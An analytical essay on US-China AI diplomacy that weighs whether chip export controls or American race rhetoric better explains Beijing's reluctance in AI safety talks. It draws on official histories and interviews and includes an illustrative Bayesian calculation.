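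American officials still described AI as a race. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi would set up some "joint guardrails", and in the same appearance said "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement kept "AI". Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models "dangerous", blaming them for AI-based cyberattacks. He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*).

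Beijing heard this hostile language from the people it was negotiating with and kept negotiating, which is strong evidence that such language isn't enough to keep China from talking. It is also harder to argue that race framing made Washington uninterested in 2025, since the same administration used the same framing in 2026 and wanted a dialogue. The language may still make Beijing suspicious of particular proposals. When Bessent offers to exchange testing methods and also says that Chinese models are the threat, a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what the tests are for.

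### What a dialogue does not settle

Triolo's claim that American policy "has blocked" progress towards shared safety rules is the strongest version of the case against the controls, and it is hard to maintain for the talks themselves after 2026. A narrower version is still plausible, in which the controls may have soured the Geneva talks in May 2024 but mattered less two years later. At the time of Geneva, Chinese firms had fewer domestic chips, Beijing had not yet used rare earths to win a truce, and no model like Mythos had frightened it. We cannot tell from the 2026 talks how Geneva would have gone without the controls.

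Beijing made almost no commitments in 2026. It agreed to hold talks, set up a channel and accept a general principle of human control. Those who think China distrusts any limit while it is behind would have expected this, as would those who think it will not accept limits while the chip controls last. Washington's commitments were no stronger. Trump said in November that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out anything that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

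The events of 2026 gave mixed support to McGuire's prediction. He advised a safety dialogue that left out export controls, and Beijing accepted roughly that in September. He also argued that China would accept real limits only after an AI disaster or a much wider American lead. Mythos caused a scare but not a disaster, and it led to talks without limits, as he might have expected.

The American lead seems to have shrunk on at least one measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in early October. Beijing therefore became more willing to talk while the gap was closing, which fits poorly with the view that pressure makes China more willing to negotiate. McGuire could answer that benchmark scores don't measure the gap in computing power, and that he was predicting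 an agreement on limits, which the two governments have not yet attempted.

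## Whether words and controls can be separated as causes

Chinese officials encountered the chip controls and American talk of a lead over China together, often from the same people and within the same few weeks, so knowing which came first does not settle which one Beijing was reacting to.

A quarrel between neighbours shows why words and controls are hard to separate as causes. Suppose a homeowner tells the whole street that the family next door cannot be trusted. The street votes for a high fence, the fence blocks the family's light, and the family stops coming to residents' meetings. The family is reacting to the fence, but the street would not have built it without the talk. The talk has a mediated effect on the family's attendance, because it works through the fence.

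Now suppose an old boundary dispute led the homeowner both to complain about the family and to put up the fence himself. Because the dispute caused both, persuading him to speak politely would leave the fence standing. He might also paint a warning about thieves on the side facing the family. The fence would then be a message as well as an obstacle, and nobody could say how much of the family's anger was about the blocked light and how much was about the warning.

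Each version implies a different remedy. If threatening words led to the chip rules, softer words will not undo them, and Washington would have to change the rules themselves. If fear of China produced both the words and the rules, that fear will probably produce new restrictions even after Washington drops an old one. If Beijing takes the rules as a message, Washington might help by explaining them differently, without selling China more chips.

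### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule, Jake Sullivan explained the new approach to the Special Competitive Studies Project (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said Washington had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but he thought this no longer suited the times. In technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States had to keep the largest lead it could.

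His remarks on export controls named Russia but not China. He said the controls imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that such controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Readers in Beijing would have recognized China in his description of a competitor that was determined to overtake American technology and would spend almost without limit to do it.

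The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, suggests that the speech did not cause the rule, even though it came first. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why Washington should not use against Russia the legal tool it was planning to use against China. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and in August officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its two best AI chips. The speech therefore announced a policy that the administration had already chosen, though the belief behind the speech may still have produced the rule.

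Beijing had almost no time to react to the words alone. According to CSIS, the public learned of the Nvidia restrictions on 1 September. Sullivan spoke on 16 September, and on 30 September Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council said at an event that the United States had to "try to extend absolute advantage" (Brookings, *Global China*, 2022). The rule came out a week later. One of the few responses to the speech itself published by Chinese outlets is Lamb (2022), an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN that discusses the speech alongside the "Cold War mentality" of the American national security strategy. It appeared in late November, almost seven weeks after the rule, and CGTN noted that the views were the author's own.

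Taiwan makes the events of that autumn even harder to interpret. Beijing suspended climate and military talks in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit in August. A former official told The Wire China that China's military response also created an "enabling environment" for the chip controls and made them more urgent. The crisis therefore both damaged relations and sped up the rule. If Chinese officials were colder towards Washington that winter, some of that coldness may have been left over from August rather than a reaction to the chip rule.

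Sullivan also used gentler language, calling the policy a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. He told The Wire China in 2026 that the phrase was partly meant to show restraint, so that Beijing would be careful about retaliating. He thinks it worked, because he found China's early retaliation manageable. If so, words affected how Beijing responded to a fixed set of controls. But Sullivan is judging his own strategy, and the rule did leave many commercial chips on sale, so Beijing may have responded to the restraint in the rule rather than to the phrase.

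Other Americans interpreted the rules more aggressively. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls and American industrial policy as two halves of one strategy to push China back as far as possible and "catapult" the United States toward AGI. That is a think tank's view, but Chinese analysts read American think tanks, and by December 2024 BIS itself was saying it wanted to slow China's advanced AI. From then on, a Chinese official who objected to the controls was also objecting to their stated purpose.

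### From research bodies to the White House

Several people who had argued for chip restrictions at research organizations went on to write them in government. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote CSET reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who now argues that Beijing distrusts any limit on its AI, led research at the commission. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration.

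Their careers show a concrete route for the mediated effect, from reports about China and AI to a rule. McGuire told The Wire China that the idea took shape when the commission's staff noticed a choke point in the chip supply chain, a stage where a few companies in friendly countries controlled what everyone needed. He said Trump's measures against Huawei had shown that Washington had the legal tools to use it. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, names choke-point thinking and compute governance as the two main sources of the controls. He says former CSET officials drove the policy and heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking.

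However, an administration also hires people whose views it already shares. Sullivan told The Wire China that he took office convinced that China was determined to surpass the United States as the world's leading power. In 2019 he and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief adviser on Asia, had written that the era of engagement with China was over. In July 2021 he told the AI commission that authoritarian governments had "struck back" against the open internet, and pointed to China's mass video surveillance network, according to a White House transcript (2021). Given those opinions, he would have wanted staff with a plan for restricting Chinese technology. In that case, his existing distrust of China led to his speeches, the hiring of those staff and the rule.

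The policy may sometimes come before the words. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Officials or companies that want a measure for other reasons may then describe it as a response to China. The more common this is, the less anyone can infer about cause from a resemblance between a speech and a restriction.

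Chhabra is the most direct link between the controls and the AI talks. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to support them. He also co-chaired the Geneva meeting, so Yang Tao's delegation was protesting American restrictions to one of the people who had designed them.

Chhabra had an ordinary reason to be there. He ran a new directorate for technology and national security, which Sullivan told ChinaTalk his team had created, and AI risk was a natural subject for that office. But a Chinese delegate could have taken the choice of chairman as a sign that the safety talks and the controls were part of a single policy. Outsiders do not know whether anyone did.

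Chhabra later joined Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he describes three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread them around the world and to use them. He says Anthropic emphasises export controls because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for several years. His words and the policy he helped write could easily come from the same belief, but an interview he gave after leaving government is weak evidence of what he believed in 2022.

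### Military uses and older China policy

Washington might have restricted chip exports to China even without Matheny, Chhabra or Buchanan. Kot's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces American export controls on China back to the 1950s and explains their changes without giving AGI a special role. In his account, the changes depended mostly on whether Washington saw China as a military threat and whether American officials believed they could tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones.

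During the Korean War the United States imposed a total embargo on China, harsher than the one on the Soviet Union. Nixon relaxed it in 1971, and in the 1980s Washington sold China some military equipment because it wanted a counterweight to Moscow. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it stopped arms sales but kept selling advanced civilian goods to buyers it considered civilian. Kot cites an estimate that $22.6 billion worth of controlled American technology went to China in 2020, about 98 percent of it without a licence.

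Then confidence in the distinction collapsed. Under Xi, Beijing pushed civilian firms to support the armed forces, and Washington blacklisted more and more of them. In May 2019, by Kot's count, the Entity List included 132 Chinese names listed for supporting the Chinese military. In March 2025, it included 712. He concludes that U.S. officials came to see listing companies one by one as inadequate and turned to restricting the whole country.

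Trump's first administration had also begun to use choke points before Biden's researchers arrived. It blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Sullivan said the Trump administration "pioneered" this kind of restriction, though he had reason to claim the idea for his own team.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, defend the official military reasons for the October rule. They answer the objection that a military measure would not have covered civilian buyers. The United States had for decades banned exports to China of anything designed or modified for weapons, so any further step against the Chinese military had to restrict ordinary commercial goods. They say the rule came when it did because Nvidia's H100 had arrived, and officials wanted to keep this much better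 chip than its predecessor from Chinese buyers.

This history explains the limits on chip factories better than it explains the limits on AI chips. According to The Wire China, the future officials began work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, and the limits on AI chips were an extension of that plan. Rasser and Wolf themselves write that BIS restricted the chips because of their role in AI. Without the researchers, Washington would probably have gone on blacklisting companies and might well have restricted equipment. It might also have restricted AI chips eventually, perhaps after ChatGPT made their importance obvious. That is a guess, but it matters because the limits on AI chips are the part of the rule most relevant to AI talks.

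Kot's theory has the same weakness as the arguments about rhetoric. Officials who already distrust China will find it harder to believe that a Chinese buyer is civilian. Those doubts may in turn lead them to impose controls, or distrust may cause the doubts and the controls separately. Kot describes both possibilities in his final chapter and leaves the question to later research.

### A worked example

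Simple numbers help to show what the disagreement depends on. Every number below is an assumption made for illustration, and none comes from data.

Suppose initially that Beijing's reluctance is equally likely to be due to the chip controls, threat rhetoric or neither. The probability of the official talks of 2026 might have been 0.2 if the controls were the cause, because most of the controls remained. It might have been 0.4 if rhetoric was the cause, because American officials still spoke of a race but at least proposed a dialogue, and 0.6 if neither was the cause, because neither would have stood in the way.

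Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities after new evidence, multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. This gives about 0.07 for the controls, 0.13 for rhetoric and 0.20 for neither. Each result is then divided by their total, 0.40, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent. The controls fall to about 17 percent, rhetoric stays at 33, and the probability that neither is the cause rises to 50.

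By 2026 Chinese firms were making far more of their own AI chips, so the controls may have hurt less than they did in 2024. In that case, talks were quite likely even if the controls had caused the earlier reluctance. Under this assumption, the first probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the others stay the same.

| Explanation | Starting odds | Assumed probability of talks | New odds | Probability if self-reliance softened the controls | New odds |
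|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 33% | 0.2 | 17% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Threat rhetoric | 33% | 0.4 | 33% | 0.4 | 27% |
| Neither | 33% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 40% |

Export controls are again as likely an explanation for China's reluctance as they were before considering the talks. One judgement about Chinese chips has made them a more likely explanation than threat rhetoric, which previously ranked higher, even though there is no new evidence about rhetoric.

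For any probability *p* of talks given that the controls were the cause, the updated probability that the controls were the cause is *p* / (*p* + 1), because the equal starting probabilities cancel out and the probabilities of talks under the other two explanations, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1. The controls become more likely than rhetoric once *p* passes 0.4, and more likely than the "neither" explanation once *p* passes 0.6. Even if *p* were 1, the probability that the controls were the cause would reach only 50 percent, so under these assumptions the talks could not make the controls more likely than the other two explanations combined.

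Someone who prefers 0.5 can point to China's progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran find that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips has not visibly changed Beijing's drive to build its own AI hardware and software. But they also think those chips would help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term. China can still be short of chips while it moves towards self-reliance, which is a reason to choose a lower number.

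Hindsight is another problem. An analyst who raises the number after seeing the talks resume is fitting the theory to the result, which can be done with almost any theory. A forecast made before the talks is less open to this problem. In 2022 Matt Sheehan expected the worst damage to China's chip access to last one to three years, or until 2025 at the latest. That gives some independent support to a number above 0.2, though he was forecasting China's chip supply, not its diplomacy.

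Beijing took part in talks in 2026 but made almost no firm commitments, and all three explanations predicted that lack of commitments. If it had a probability of 0.9 under each explanation, adding it to the calculation would not change the odds between them.

The example also has to put each possible history under one heading, but a history in which one cause works through the other belongs under both. If the threat narrative produced the chip rule and the rule produced Beijing's reluctance, a historian asking how the trouble began would attribute the reluctance to rhetoric, while a negotiator asking what to change next month would attribute it to the controls. People who disagree about the cause may therefore agree about every event but be answering different questions.

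### Evidence that could separate the causes

Researchers could begin by collecting every Chinese readout, press answer and ministry statement about AI and the United States since 2018, and marking whether each one objects to restrictions, to language about a race or a Chinese threat, to both or to neither. Two people would mark the texts separately so that their agreement could be measured. Kot similarly searched the official American reasons for blacklisting Chinese companies and found the phrase "military modernization" in at least 471 cases and "military-civil fusion" in 175.

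The dates of Chinese complaints would matter more than the totals. Foreign ministries usually respond to what other governments do, so complaints about restrictions would probably outnumber complaints about language even if Chinese leaders cared more about the language. A rise in complaints about talk of an AI race after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, while Washington was allowing some chip sales again, would be more informative. Some phrases would be hard to classify, such as "Cold War mentality", which can refer to a speech or an export rule.

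Interviews with Chinese participants would help explain the meetings. The Wire China's interviews explain how Washington made the controls, but there is no comparable account of how Beijing prepared for Geneva. Questions about paperwork would be more useful than questions about motives. Interviewers could ask what the delegation's instructions said about chips, when officials added that point, and which American texts the delegates had read beforehand. They could also ask whether Beijing had prepared any commitment to offer if Washington gave way. Serving officials would need permission to speak, and retired ones might repeat the public line. Scholars who attend unofficial dialogues may be easier to approach, and Sullivan thinks that what each side learns there reaches its government.

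The best evidence would come from cases where either the controls or the rhetoric changed and the other did not. US policy has produced a few, though none fully isolates one factor. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would license H200 sales, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* recounts, while his officials kept describing AI as a race. Five months later the two governments agreed to new talks. The timing fits the controls explanation, but Mythos had alarmed both governments in the meantime, and Beijing did not rush to buy the chips.

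Japan and the Netherlands offer a comparison because they reluctantly agreed in January 2023 to join the American limits on chipmaking equipment, with less talk of beating China. If Beijing is as guarded about AI risk with the Dutch as with the Americans, the controls are probably the larger cause. If Chinese officials speak freely with the Dutch, American rhetoric or power is more likely to be the obstacle. Japan is a worse test because Beijing has restricted travel and rare-earth exports to it in a dispute over remarks its prime minister made about Taiwan in November 2025.

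Congress may soon provide another case. Chatham House reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. If Congress tightened the rules while Trump stayed on friendly terms with Xi, the controls would change without a change in the president's tone. Beijing's next steps in the AI dialogue would then be better evidence of the controls' effect than its reaction to the October 2022 rule, which came around the same time as Sullivan's speech and the Taiwan crisis.

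Analysts could avoid much of the hindsight problem by writing down their probabilities before such a case arises. The assumed figures in the worked example took a few minutes to choose, and anyone who thinks the controls or the rhetoric explain China's reluctance could publish their own probabilities before Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December.
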